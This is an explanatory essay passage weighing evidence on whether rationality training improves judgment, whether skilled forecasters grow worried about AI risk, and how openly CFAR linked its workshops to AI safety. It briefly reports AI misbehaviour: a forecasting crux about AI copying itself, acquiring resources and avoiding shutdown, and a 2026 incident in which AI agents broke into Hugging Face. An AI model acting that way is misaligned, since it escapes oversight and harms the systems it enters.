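These participants were taking a test on biases they had just studied, and they may have recognized what the questions were testing. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge addressed that objection in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They gave similar training to 290 graduate students in three professional programs. The students also solved a business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without knowing it was connected to the training. Scheduling determined whether they were trained before or after the case. Students trained before the case were less likely to choose the inferior option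 that fit their initial hypothesis. This is better evidence of transfer, though it concerns one bias and one classroom decision.

Broader instruction also has a measurable effect. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami et al., 2015) combined 341 effect sizes from experiments and quasi-experiments that used standardized tests of critical thinking. The average effect was 0.30, with large differences between studies. Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring all helped. CFAR's workshops offered plenty of all three, so there is reason to expect some benefit from them. But a higher score on a critical-thinking test falls well short of better judgment about a new technology.

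### The missing achievements

Some critics thought they could judge the training without a study, by looking at what its teachers and students had accomplished. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had been looking into the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in May 2012, he observed that its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were more rational than other people, and that they were about to set up a group to train others. He knew of no compelling evidence that they were more rational.

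Karnofsky had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, which supporters had pointed him to. But he did not accept them as evidence, because someone can write sensible essays about what makes a good basketball player without being able to play. He wanted to see successful businesses, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or wealth and power, and he saw fewer of these than he would expect from people qualified to teach rationality. He said he was open to other kinds of evidence.

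Karnofsky also thought the institute's belief that it was unusually rational was doing harm, because an organization that believes this can blame every rejection on the other side's reasoning and miss the chance to improve its own arguments. He considered that the institute might be teaching rationality to win better support for its mission over time. If so, he argued, it was even more important to test whether its own views came from superior reasoning, and he saw no such tests.

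Achievement is a rough test of reasoning because it also depends on talent, money, luck and goals. Someone who works on an unpopular problem may reason well for years and achieve little. Karnofsky was writing about the people who planned to teach, when almost nobody had taken the course, so his argument is weak evidence about the workshops' effect. It does show that the teachers began without a record that would justify taking their methods on trust.

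Successful alumni would not prove that CFAR's training improves reasoning, because CFAR chose its participants, and many of them were already capable and ambitious when they applied. One person who attended its first workshop, in May 2012, mainly to meet people, believed at the time that the benefits were almost entirely due to who had been selected. The same person later credited CFAR with a handful of techniques that seemed real.

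The community's early hopes had faded by the time *The Craft And The Codex* appeared on the blog Slate Star Codex. The post reports a widespread feeling that the community had made the least progress on the art of rationality. Meanwhile, AI alignment had become a developing scientific field, and effective altruism was large and well funded. The post still praises early work on how to change one's mind.

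### Salamon's own assessment

The most informed criticism came from Salamon (2022), who wrote in *Comment reply* that CFAR "got less far" than one might have hoped toward an art of rationality that helps people make progress on hard problems such as AI risk. She called her explanation for this personal guesswork and said that others at CFAR had different views.

She blamed the way CFAR had chosen what to teach. CFAR kept a class if the staff were convinced it was useful, students liked it and seemed changed by it, and the staff liked the changes. It gave much less weight to whether the class helped anyone make lasting progress on an outside problem. An instructor who checked for such progress would work more slowly, with less predictable results, and would probably impress fewer people than one who kept refining a class that students enjoyed.

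Salamon had hoped that participants' own goals, such as doing well in graduate school, speaking better in public or getting more done at work, would provide the missing test. She later concluded that for most such goals, the easiest way to feel progress is to get better at influencing other people or oneself. Someone who wants to be seen as a good scientist, for example, can make progress without doing better science, whereas a programmer soon finds out whether the code runs.

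Her example involved "internal double crux", a technique she had developed. A person holds a conversation between two parts of their own mind that disagree, such as an abstract belief and a gut feeling, until both can accept the same conclusion. She used it with a man she calls Bob, who had burned out badly while working on AI safety. After the session, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out again. He went back to the work and burned out badly again about a year later.

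Bob would have given the session an excellent review on the day, but the worry that the technique removed had been correct. Salamon had several similar stories, and came to suspect that the technique often helped people talk themselves into things they had some other motive to believe. A handful of remembered cases cannot establish how often this happened, but they show why satisfaction at the end of a workshop, or even for some months afterward, is a poor guide to whether someone's judgment has improved.

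Salamon also argued that self-improvement in general is hard to assess, because people who change how their minds work must use those same minds to judge whether the change was good. She described group pressures that made errors harder to notice. Still, she believed the workshops had given many people a good deal of value, both directly and through the people they met. She remembered programs for MIRI's researchers as sometimes fruitful, because there the staff could see whether a technique helped someone with a research problem.

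### What alumni say they gained

Former participants tend to describe benefits that neither a bias test nor a list of awards would show. *CFAR Retrospective* reports two close friendships that probably would not have formed otherwise, a more systematic daily life, and several useful trigger-action plans. It attributes most of the value to habits of thought that were hard to describe.

The same author doubted that a workshop was the most efficient way to make friends. Still, a friendship can change a person's life more than a lesson does, because a friend may suggest a job, join a project or point out a mistake. Another alumnus compared CFAR to someone who fertilizes the soil without deciding what will grow there, and gave it partial credit for everything in their life since 2015. On this view, the workshops help in a general way, and it is a mistake to try to trace each later success to a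 particular class.

Keys wrote that the effects he wanted to measure could come from a technique, an insight in conversation, a new friend, or a changed self-image. Counting all of these is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether people should attend the workshop, but it makes the results weak support for the curriculum. Four days in the same house with the same people, but with lessons on an unrelated subject such as cooking, might have produced some of the same gains.

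Participants' enthusiasm is weak evidence that rationality training works, as some of them admit. *Thoughts on the January CFAR workshop*, written by an attendee, calls the event "totally awesome" but immediately adds that this is not strong evidence that it achieved its goals. Another attendee suspected that most people got little from the lessons, and that some felt more motivated for a while because they had paid for a course on motivation.

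### From a lesson to a workshop

A forecasting lesson teaches one task, and researchers can score the results. A CFAR workshop combines dozens of techniques with new friendships, a change of surroundings and several nights of conversation, and aims to improve decisions that may take years to play out. It might be more effective than an hour of training because it is longer, but the forecasting studies can't show this because they tested a different curriculum. Calibration practice is the part of a workshop most similar to that curriculum, and it takes up only a small share of the time.

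It is therefore reasonable to expect participants who practice calibration to become somewhat better at giving probabilities. Many participants may plausibly also become more organized and more satisfied with their work, though some of the reported change may have come from ordinary recovery or from learning which answers sound good. The improvement version of the indirect route requires people's research or policy work on AI risk to get better, and none of these studies measured whether it did.

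An organization of CFAR's size could have run a better test. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the average in the critical-thinking studies, a trial needs about 175 people in each group. At 25 participants per workshop, CFAR would have had to fill seven workshops by lottery and ask an equal number of applicants to wait. Both groups could then have forecast the same few dozen real events over the following year. Keys explained that CFAR had decided against random admission for his study because it was expensive to find people who wanted to come and then keep them away for a year.

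## Do people who reason well come to worry about AI on their own?

Defenders of the camps and workshops answer the charge of recruiting by saying that students who learn to think clearly will notice AI risk and take it seriously on their own. Even a long list of clear thinkers who worry about AI cannot establish that clear thinking caused their worry.

The claim is that, among people who have heard the main arguments on both sides, better reasoning makes them more likely to conclude that AI risk deserves serious effort, even when no teacher or friend is pressing them to. It is limited to people who have heard the arguments because nobody can weigh a case they haven't heard. "Deserves serious effort" is a weaker conclusion than "is likely", because someone can think a catastrophe improbable and still want people working to prevent it.

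The claim would be supported if skilled reasoners with no ties to the field were more worried than less skilled people with the same information, or if skilled people who disagreed became more concerned as they talked. The best support would come from an experiment in which randomly assigned reasoning lessons made people more concerned. The claim would be weakened if skilled outsiders were less worried than others, or if skilled people on both sides understood each other well and still did not change their minds, since something other than skill would then be determining their views.

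Psychologists can test for some of the relevant traits, including cognitive reflection (the tendency to check a tempting first answer), numeracy (skill with numbers and probabilities), and actively open-minded thinking (the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view). A survey could compare scores on these tests with concern about AI, but any correlation would be hard to interpret, because people with high scores may also be more likely to study computer science and to have friends who talk about AI. Forecasting tournaments come closer to a proper test, because their organizers can start with people who have a record of good judgment and show everyone the same arguments.

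### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the label in the early geopolitical tournaments, and others earned it later through high accuracy on a public forecasting site.

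Participants gave probabilities, wrote out their reasons, and argued with one another for months. The Institute offered money for persuasive explanations. Since nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, it also paid people for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, discussed the results with Rodriguez and Harris in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). A "catastrophe" here means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives each group's typical forecast. For a particular danger, the specialists are the people who study it.

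| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | Almost the same |

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at about an eighth of the specialists' figure. The two groups agreed about asteroids and other natural dangers, where there is a long record to work from, so the gap over AI cannot be explained by specialists giving higher numbers for everything.

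These forecasts are the best evidence against the defenders' claim. Superforecasters are unusually good at the skill that calibration classes try to teach. They had months to hear the case for AI risk from people who believed it, and a financial reason to take persuasion seriously. If good reasoning led people to high estimates of the danger, this group should have reached them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants, even the most active, changed their minds. Those best at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower odds of disaster from every source.

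This evidence counts less against the weaker claim that AI risk deserves effort. A 0.38% chance of eight billion deaths is about 30 million expected deaths. Before and after the tournament, the organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, and both superforecasters and specialists gave AI the largest share. This shows that a person can think an AI disaster is unlikely and still rank AI first among existential risks. The question didn't include other causes, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters would put AI ahead of malaria or schools.

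The specialists' higher figures are not a neutral standard either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and AI risk was already a leading concern in that movement. About half of the specialists dropped out, while 19% of the superforecasters did. One commenter on the announcement suggested that the specialists who agreed to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, which would also make them more receptive to the case for AI risk.

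How the Institute asks for estimates also matters. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") than when they answered in percentages. An Institute employee expected a smaller effect among specialists and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but did not know how much smaller. Differences of a fraction of a percentage point may therefore mean little, but both groups answered the same questions and their estimates were still far apart.

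Another commenter observed that some forecasters with excellent recent records, including the team Samotsvety, gave higher odds of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The commenter conceded that these were only a few cases and that belonging to the same community might explain the higher odds.

### Eight weeks of argument

The two camps may have disagreed because they had not talked enough. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and had them work on the disagreement for eight weeks. The Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarizes the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024.

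The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group consisted of 11 specialists referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. The Institute wanted to learn whether the gap between the groups' views would shrink. It had picked people for their opposing views, so the size of the initial gap is not a finding.

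The discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. The median sceptic began with a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended with 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, so part of this small change came from outside the discussion.

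Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and afterward each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Karger saw no evidence that a thousand hours would have produced agreement.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change people's minds about the longer term. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

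A little probability shows why the figure is so low. Suppose someone's current estimate of catastrophe is P. They think the crux has a chance c of coming true, and their estimate would become P₁ if it did and P₀ if it did not. To be consistent, they need

P = c × P₁ + (1 − c) × P₀

The sceptics were willing to update a great deal on a demonstration of dangerous abilities, but they did not expect to see one. They gave this crux about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. These figures imply that their estimate would barely change without such a demonstration, falling to about 0.09%.

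The two sides agreed on a surprising amount. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or a severe drop in well-being within the next thousand years. They disagreed mainly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

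Several sceptics said they did not find their own figures reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of mass death. A defender could fairly count such people as good reasoners who worry about AI. But a 17-year-old deciding whether to give up a career in physics may need to know whether the danger is 20 or 400 years away.

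The underlying disagreement was partly about method. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the observation that species have often gone extinct when a more intelligent one arrived, and they gave arguments with many steps more weight.

A rationality course could make students more or less worried about AI, depending on which reasoning habits it teaches. Forecasting lessons teach students to start with how often similar things have happened, which would tend to make them more sceptical of AI risk. Lessons in following an argument wherever it leads, however strange the conclusion, would tend to make them more concerned. Both habits count as good reasoning, so the person who designs the syllabus may unintentionally determine which view students end up with.

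### Does skill bring agreement?

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the 2022 tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) consider why the arguments changed so few people's minds. They write that the result would be puzzling if participants weighed evidence ideally, but makes more sense if people look for support for what they already believe, especially on questions where nobody will soon prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other participants were.

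In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues described a well-known experiment suggesting that skill can make this habit worse. They showed some of their 1,111 American participants results from an invented skin cream trial and asked whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
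|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw the counts but not the last column. The percentages show that people did better without the cream, though it looks effective at first glance because the largest number is 223. For some participants, Kahan's team swapped the column headings, which made the cream effective. People with higher numeracy were right more often.

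Other participants saw the same numbers, now labeled as a comparison of crime in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not. Highly numerate participants again did well when the correct answer suited their politics, but those whose politics it contradicted were about 45 percentage points less likely to find it. Among less numerate participants, the gap was about 25 points. Kahan's explanation was that numerate people check the arithmetic when they dislike their first answer and stop early when they like it.

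Later tests cast doubt on the part about numeracy. *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, did not find that more numerate people were more biased. Neither did *No Association between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample* (2023), by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand. It would therefore be wrong to tell a camp that its lessons will make students more partisan. But if numerate people are about as biased as everyone else, numerical skill gives little protection against bias either.

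AI risk has not divided Americans by party the way guns have, but a person's friends or employer can give them a similar motive. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI. The Institute thought the most likely reason was that people treat a trusted friend's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That can be sensible, but it also means that a student's conclusion about AI will depend partly on whom they have learned to trust, which at a camp includes the instructors.

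### How the forecasts turned out

Nobody can check the estimates for 2100 yet, but by 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

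| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists had thought each outcome two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. If the superforecasters gave low odds of catastrophe partly because they expected AI to improve slowly, their estimates deserve less weight, since that expectation has held up poorly.

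It is harder to say how much less. The four results about AI are not independent tests, because a single mistake about the general pace of progress would distort all of them. Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. Neither group, judged by its individual forecasters, did better than a simple rule that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

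The superforecasters' caution served them better on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the specialists expected $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters had also predicted less progress than the specialists on AI, where they were less accurate. They seem to expect slow change in general rather than to underestimate AI in particular.

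The Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and their estimates of existential risk. If good judgment led to concern, the more accurate forecasters should have been more worried. They were neither more nor less worried, so the result doesn't support the sceptics either. Predicting a benchmark score two years ahead may have little to do with predicting what goals an advanced system will have or how governments will react to it.

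Other forecasters have done better on short-term progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close, except on a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 percentage points too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of specialists, superforecasters and members of the public for a three-year survey, described in *Introducing LEAP*. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Over nine months, the specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose further, from 7.50 to 7.89, about where the specialists had started.

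Panelists may still be underestimating how fast AI is improving. They also forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among specialists and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed.

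People can expect AI to have a large effect without expecting a bad one. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters, the group with the best forecasting records, thought AI would be somewhat or very good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of specialists and 42.0% of the public. Someone can hold that view and still see a small chance of disaster.

### Why concerned alumni prove little

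Camps that teach rationality can usually point to former students who now work on AI safety, but those students may have got there for reasons other than learning to think clearly. A camp that advertises a mix of mathematics, decision-making and AI will attract teenagers who are already interested in AI. Students then spend ten days with staff and classmates who may know the arguments about AI risk and care about them. Alumni who take up the cause are also easier to count than those who go into other fields, because they are more likely to stay in touch, come back as counselors and write about their experience.

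Suppose 40 of a hypothetical camp's 100 alumni consider AI risk a priority two years later. To find out what the camp contributed, researchers could randomly assign 500 suitable applicants to five equal groups. One group would stay on a waiting list, and the other four would attend camps of the same length and quality but with different content. "AI exposure" here means hearing the arguments for AI risk and living with people who find them convincing.

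| Group of 100 students | Concerned about AI two years later (invented) |
|---|---|
| Waiting list | 20 |
| Camp with unrelated mathematics | 22 |
| Camp with reasoning lessons only | 24 |
| Camp with AI exposure only | 33 |
| Camp with reasoning lessons and AI exposure | 40 |

Of the 40 alumni who worry about AI, 20 would have worried without attending any camp, because of their earlier interests or what they went on to read. Another 2 worry because they attended a camp of some kind, 11 because of exposure to AI, and 7 because of the reasoning lessons. Someone who met only the alumni could easily credit the lessons with all 40.

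The split depends on the order in which one adds the parts. In this example, reasoning lessons add only 2 students when nobody at the camp discusses AI, but 7 when everyone does, because the lessons help students follow the arguments. An organizer could quote either number. The 2 shows how much the lessons help students find the issue on their own. The defenders' claim is closer to the 7, since it assumes that people have heard the arguments, but friends and staff were also pressing those students toward one view.

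A cleaner trial would leave out the enthusiasts. All participants would read two essays of equal length and quality, one for and one against taking AI risk seriously, but only some would take the reasoning lessons first. The researchers would need to check that the lessons had improved reasoning, for instance by scoring participants' forecasts on other subjects, because there is little evidence that the workshops do.

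Studies of rationality training should also present students with a frightening theory that is known to be false. If trained students became more worried about that theory as well as about AI, the lessons would have made them easier to alarm. Ideally, training helps people tell good arguments from bad ones, whatever it does to their opinion of AI.

The main obstacle to a trial is the number of people it would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 33% and 40%, it would need about 740 people in each group. At 30 students per camp, that is about 25 camps per group, and more in practice because students at the same camp influence one another. An online trial would be feasible, since the best-supported forecasting lessons take less than an hour. It could not reproduce ten days in a shared house, but the defenders' claim is about reasoning, which a short course can partly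 teach.

Yudkowsky's 2009 thought experiment about religion could serve as a template, as long as the course's teachers do not choose whom to survey.

### The worry spreads without the training

By the autumn of 2026, many people who had never attended a rationality workshop were worried about AI. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the software platform Hugging Face, and in September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected the polls and political reactions that followed.

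His collection includes a figure from the Democratic pollster David Shor, who reported that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Shor also found that the importance voters attached to AI had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. The prediction market Polymarket publicized that nearly eight in ten Americans favored slowing or stopping AI development, but credited this only to a "new national poll". That figure deserves less trust without the pollster's name or the wording of the question.

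Shor's 64% is not comparable with the forecasters' estimates. A voter who thinks it "somewhat likely" that AI "could" threaten humanity has not named a probability, and might choose 1% or 50% if asked for one. Although concern was widespread, Shor ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, roughly level with crime. Mowshowitz himself doubted that the full shift in opinion would remain after adjusting for how much attention the subject was getting.

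At a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, senators from both parties also worked out for themselves why letting AI systems build their successors could be dangerous, according to an observer whose account Mowshowitz reprints. They reasoned that if models people do not fully understand design the next ones, people will understand the next ones even less. The senators talked more about losing control than about extinction. The summer's incidents and the expert witnesses had given them some prompting.

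Representative Greg Casar came to the issue through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that directly argues AI is dangerous. Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, described a meeting planned with one representative at which about six showed up with questions. Direct argument and a series of alarming events were now reaching people whom a rationality summer camp would never have taught, seventeen years after slow progress led Yudkowsky to turn to teaching rationality.

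Widespread concern about AI among untrained people makes concern a poor sign of good reasoning. It doesn't refute the claim that good reasoners come to worry about AI, because untrained people can reach a conclusion for good reasons, bad reasons or both. But any future count of worried alumni would have to be compared with the rate among untrained people. If a camp asked its former students Shor's question and 64% thought the threat likely, they would be about as worried as people without the training.

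## What did the Center for Applied Rationality tell its participants about AI?

Applicants to the first minicamp in 2011 could read that its organizers hoped to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and that the timetable included AI. A year later, the advertised classes no longer included AI. Until the end of 2016, CFAR mostly offered the public general training in reasoning, although AI risk was an important reason Salamon and some of her colleagues worked there. In December 2016, CFAR declared AI safety its focus but continued to run general workshops.

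Advertisements and posts from those years show what CFAR told the public. The evidence about what the staff wanted and what they taught in class is mostly recollections, some written about a decade later.

### The minicamps of 2011 and 2012

MIRI ran the first minicamp from May 28 to June 4, 2011. Timelines Wiki gives the title of Salamon's advertisement as "Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk". She planned sixteen three-hour sessions: eight on rationality, five on social skills such as body language and dress, and three on existential risk, including the risk from AI and what people could already do about it.

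MIRI paid for tuition, food and beds because, Salamon wrote, reducing existential risk required "more rational, effective people" who could train to do the research, fund it, or use their influence in other ways. Applicants could therefore see who was paying and why. MIRI received 112 applications for just over 20 places. One reader felt uncomfortable about holding a program to bring in donations and suggested, perhaps as a joke, sticking to "the party line about raising the sanity waterline".

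*Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (Salamon, 2012) advertised the three 2012 minicamps. It reused much of the old advertisement but removed most of the references to existential risk.

| | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| What participants would apply rationality to | "your life, your goals, and existential risk reduction" | "your life, your goals, and the making of a better world" |
| Advertised classes on existential risk | Three sessions, nine hours | None |
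| Existential risk in individual meetings | How to get involved in research | The same, "optionally for those interested" |
| Price | Free, apart from travel | $650 for three days, $1,500 for eight |

The new price may explain part of the change, because MIRI no longer had to say why it was offering a week for free. But the fees still didn't cover the full cost, and applicants learned less from the new wording about why MIRI was running the camps.

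In 2022 Salamon recalled that the 2012 minicamps had included "a class or two on AI safety", which the organizers later dropped. Her advertisement lists no such class and offers AI safety only as a topic for optional conversation. The classes may have been added after the advertisement, since she had warned applicants that the staff were still working out the program, or she may have been thinking of 2011.

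She also remembered the project as still legally part of MIRI at the time. The corporation that became CFAR had existed on paper since July 2011, but MIRI rented the houses for the 2012 camps, and the advertised instructors included Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI. The connection was easy to see, and one reader asked for a breakdown of the costs to show that the camps weren't a fundraiser for MIRI. Someone who helped organize them replied with figures for lodging and salaries.

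A participant in the 2011 minicamp, who worked at the video game company Valve, wrote in the same discussion that he had suspected beforehand that MIRI was a little like a religion. He said the instructors talked about existential risk but never in depth, and he thought they had treated it almost too lightly. Many of the other participants were strongly sceptical of such risks. He had listened for people cheering for MIRI's side and heard none.

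Yet he left with a much higher opinion of MIRI, and he attributed his new trust in its leaders to having met Salamon, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in person. This is only one enthusiastic participant's account, and it appeared under an advertisement for the next camps. But it suggests that a week with the organizers can win someone over to their organization even when they spend little of that time on their cause.

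### CFAR without an AI class

CFAR held seven main workshops in 2013 and nine in 2014, by Timelines Wiki's count. Salamon recalls that AI had by then disappeared from the official program. Public descriptions of CFAR from the following years are consistent with this. When Open Philanthropy announced a $1,035,000 grant in 2016, it described the workshops as helping people avoid cognitive biases, form better mental habits and so make better decisions. CFAR's staff reviewed the announcement before publication.

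Journalists also presented CFAR as a kind of self-improvement. A May 2016 *Vice* profile, listed on Timelines Wiki, described it as teaching people to "think more like computers". One woman who spent five days at a workshop told a reporter that participants and staff described their thinking in terms borrowed from programming and AI. One of the first exercises was to write a "bugs list" of one's mental errors. The use of AI terms she described is very different from a class on AI risk.

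CFAR seems to have been more forthcoming with effective altruists. After CFAR changed its mission in 2016, one member of the community recalled a talk it had given at an effective altruism conference in 2014. As he remembered it, CFAR said that the world's big problems needed people who were capable, rational and altruistic, and that it could teach only a few. It therefore looked for applicants who had some of these qualities and hoped they would pick up the others from one another at a workshop.

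He had first written that CFAR said this every year, but corrected himself when he noticed that he had only one distinct memory of it. He also conceded that CFAR might not have publicized the plan well. If he remembered the talk correctly, an applicant who heard it knew that CFAR was choosing people for what they might do for the world, but someone who had only read about better habits and decisions might not have known.

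From 2015 CFAR also ran separate programs about AI. That July it held the three-week MIRI Summer Fellows program. In the same month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, recommended a grant of $111,757 for a CFAR workshop for "45 of the most promising AI students". It is unclear from Timelines Wiki whether this money paid for the fellows program or a different event. Open Philanthropy understood the fellows program to have been relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI. Anyone who read about these programs could see that CFAR was interested in AI safety, but according to Salamon, AI was still not an explicit part of the ordinary workshops.

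### What the staff wanted

Salamon's 2022 account was a reply to someone who asked how open CFAR had been about mixing rationality training with "AI-Safety evangelism". She said that its openness had "varied by year", and that the mixture had varied too, because different staff members were trying to do different things with different programs. AI risk remained a substantial motive for her in the years without an AI class, but she thought that Galef and some others did not share that motive.

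By her account, the motive led her to try to keep control of CFAR. She wanted the curriculum to include subjects such as Bayes' theorem because she thought people needed them, or would at least find them helpful, to follow the argument about AI risk. AI risk also influenced which participants she chose.

Salamon had listed Bayes' theorem in the advertisements of both 2011 and 2012, so participants knew they would be taught it, but they could see only the curriculum, not an instructor's reasons for choosing it. The theorem can raise or lower an estimate of AI risk depending on the evidence, and the lesson is the same whether the teacher hopes students will reach a higher estimate or has no view. Suppose a student gives a 2% chance that AI developers will lose control of their systems this century. Evidence that is four times as likely if this is true as if it is false changes the odds from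 2:98 to 8:98, which is a probability of about 7.5%. Evidence that is four times as likely if it is false lowers the probability to about 0.5%.

Someone who replied to Salamon doubted that the theorem was necessary. He had known nothing about Bayesian reasoning when a short story about postage stamps convinced him of the danger from AI about fifteen years earlier. In his experience, very clever people often didn't take the argument seriously even though they couldn't say what was wrong with it, while some much less clever people understood it at once. He suggested looking for people who already thought independently instead of trying to train them. If he was right, the lessons on probability did little for AI safety, and Salamon's influence over admissions may have mattered more.

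Leah Libresco, who taught and developed classes at CFAR for about a year around 2013, later gave a similar account. It had been clear to her that some colleagues worked there because they considered it their best contribution to reducing existential risk. That was not her reason, and she thought existential risk had therefore affected her view of the curriculum and recruitment much less than theirs. She used to tell people that she taught "defensive driving for your brain". She considered it a success if participants became more comfortable reasoning under uncertainty, more willing to take risks with little downside and a good expected return, and better at examining conflicting desires without forcing a quick decision.

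Libresco and Salamon both wrote long after the events, and each could compare their own motives with their colleagues'. They agree that the staff were divided. Their accounts also suggest that two instructors could have honestly given a participant different answers about what CFAR was for.

In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky, a leading figure at MIRI, described its approach as holding research workshops and handing "community growth stuff" to CFAR as far as possible. He thus saw the new organization as useful for building up the group from which MIRI drew its supporters, at a time when CFAR was advertising general skills. His words don't show that he wanted CFAR to preach about AI to its participants, and by "community growth" he may have meant growth among LessWrong readers in general.

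### December 2016

Salamon announced the new focus on December 3, 2016, arguing that AI safety needed better thinking more than it needed additional supporters. She wrote that CFAR had been thinking about AI safety, and "backchaining partly from it", since before the subject became fashionable. To backchain is to work backward from a goal to the steps that would lead there. She thus publicly acknowledged that AI safety had already influenced CFAR's plans in the years when it described its workshops as general training. She promised a later post on the reasons for the change and on "the extent to which it is in fact a change".

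The announcement was titled "CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety". At least one reader misread it as "CFAR's new focus: AI safety" and noticed the difference only when another commenter pointed it out. Salamon explained in a footnote that "we believe" described how the organization was acting, not what every staff member believed. This was a sensible precaution, since the organization's founders disagreed, but it also made the announcement harder to interpret.

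Someone who had enjoyed a workshop that May supported rationality training but was very sceptical about much of MIRI's work on AI. They wrote that they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or "at least pretends to be separate", given that the two shared staff and office space. Another commenter asked whether AI had been the "endgame all along", and had been expecting the December 2016 announcement for quite some time.

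By December 10 CFAR had disclosed its purpose in a mission statement on its website. In the discussion *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)*, readers complained about jargon such as "original seeing" and "double crux". One pointed out that the terms "existential risk" and "AI safety" appeared abruptly in the second bullet point, undefined, and would confuse anyone who didn't already know them. The author agreed to add links. Another reader thought the document was more like "Anna's thoughts on CFAR's identity" than a mission statement.

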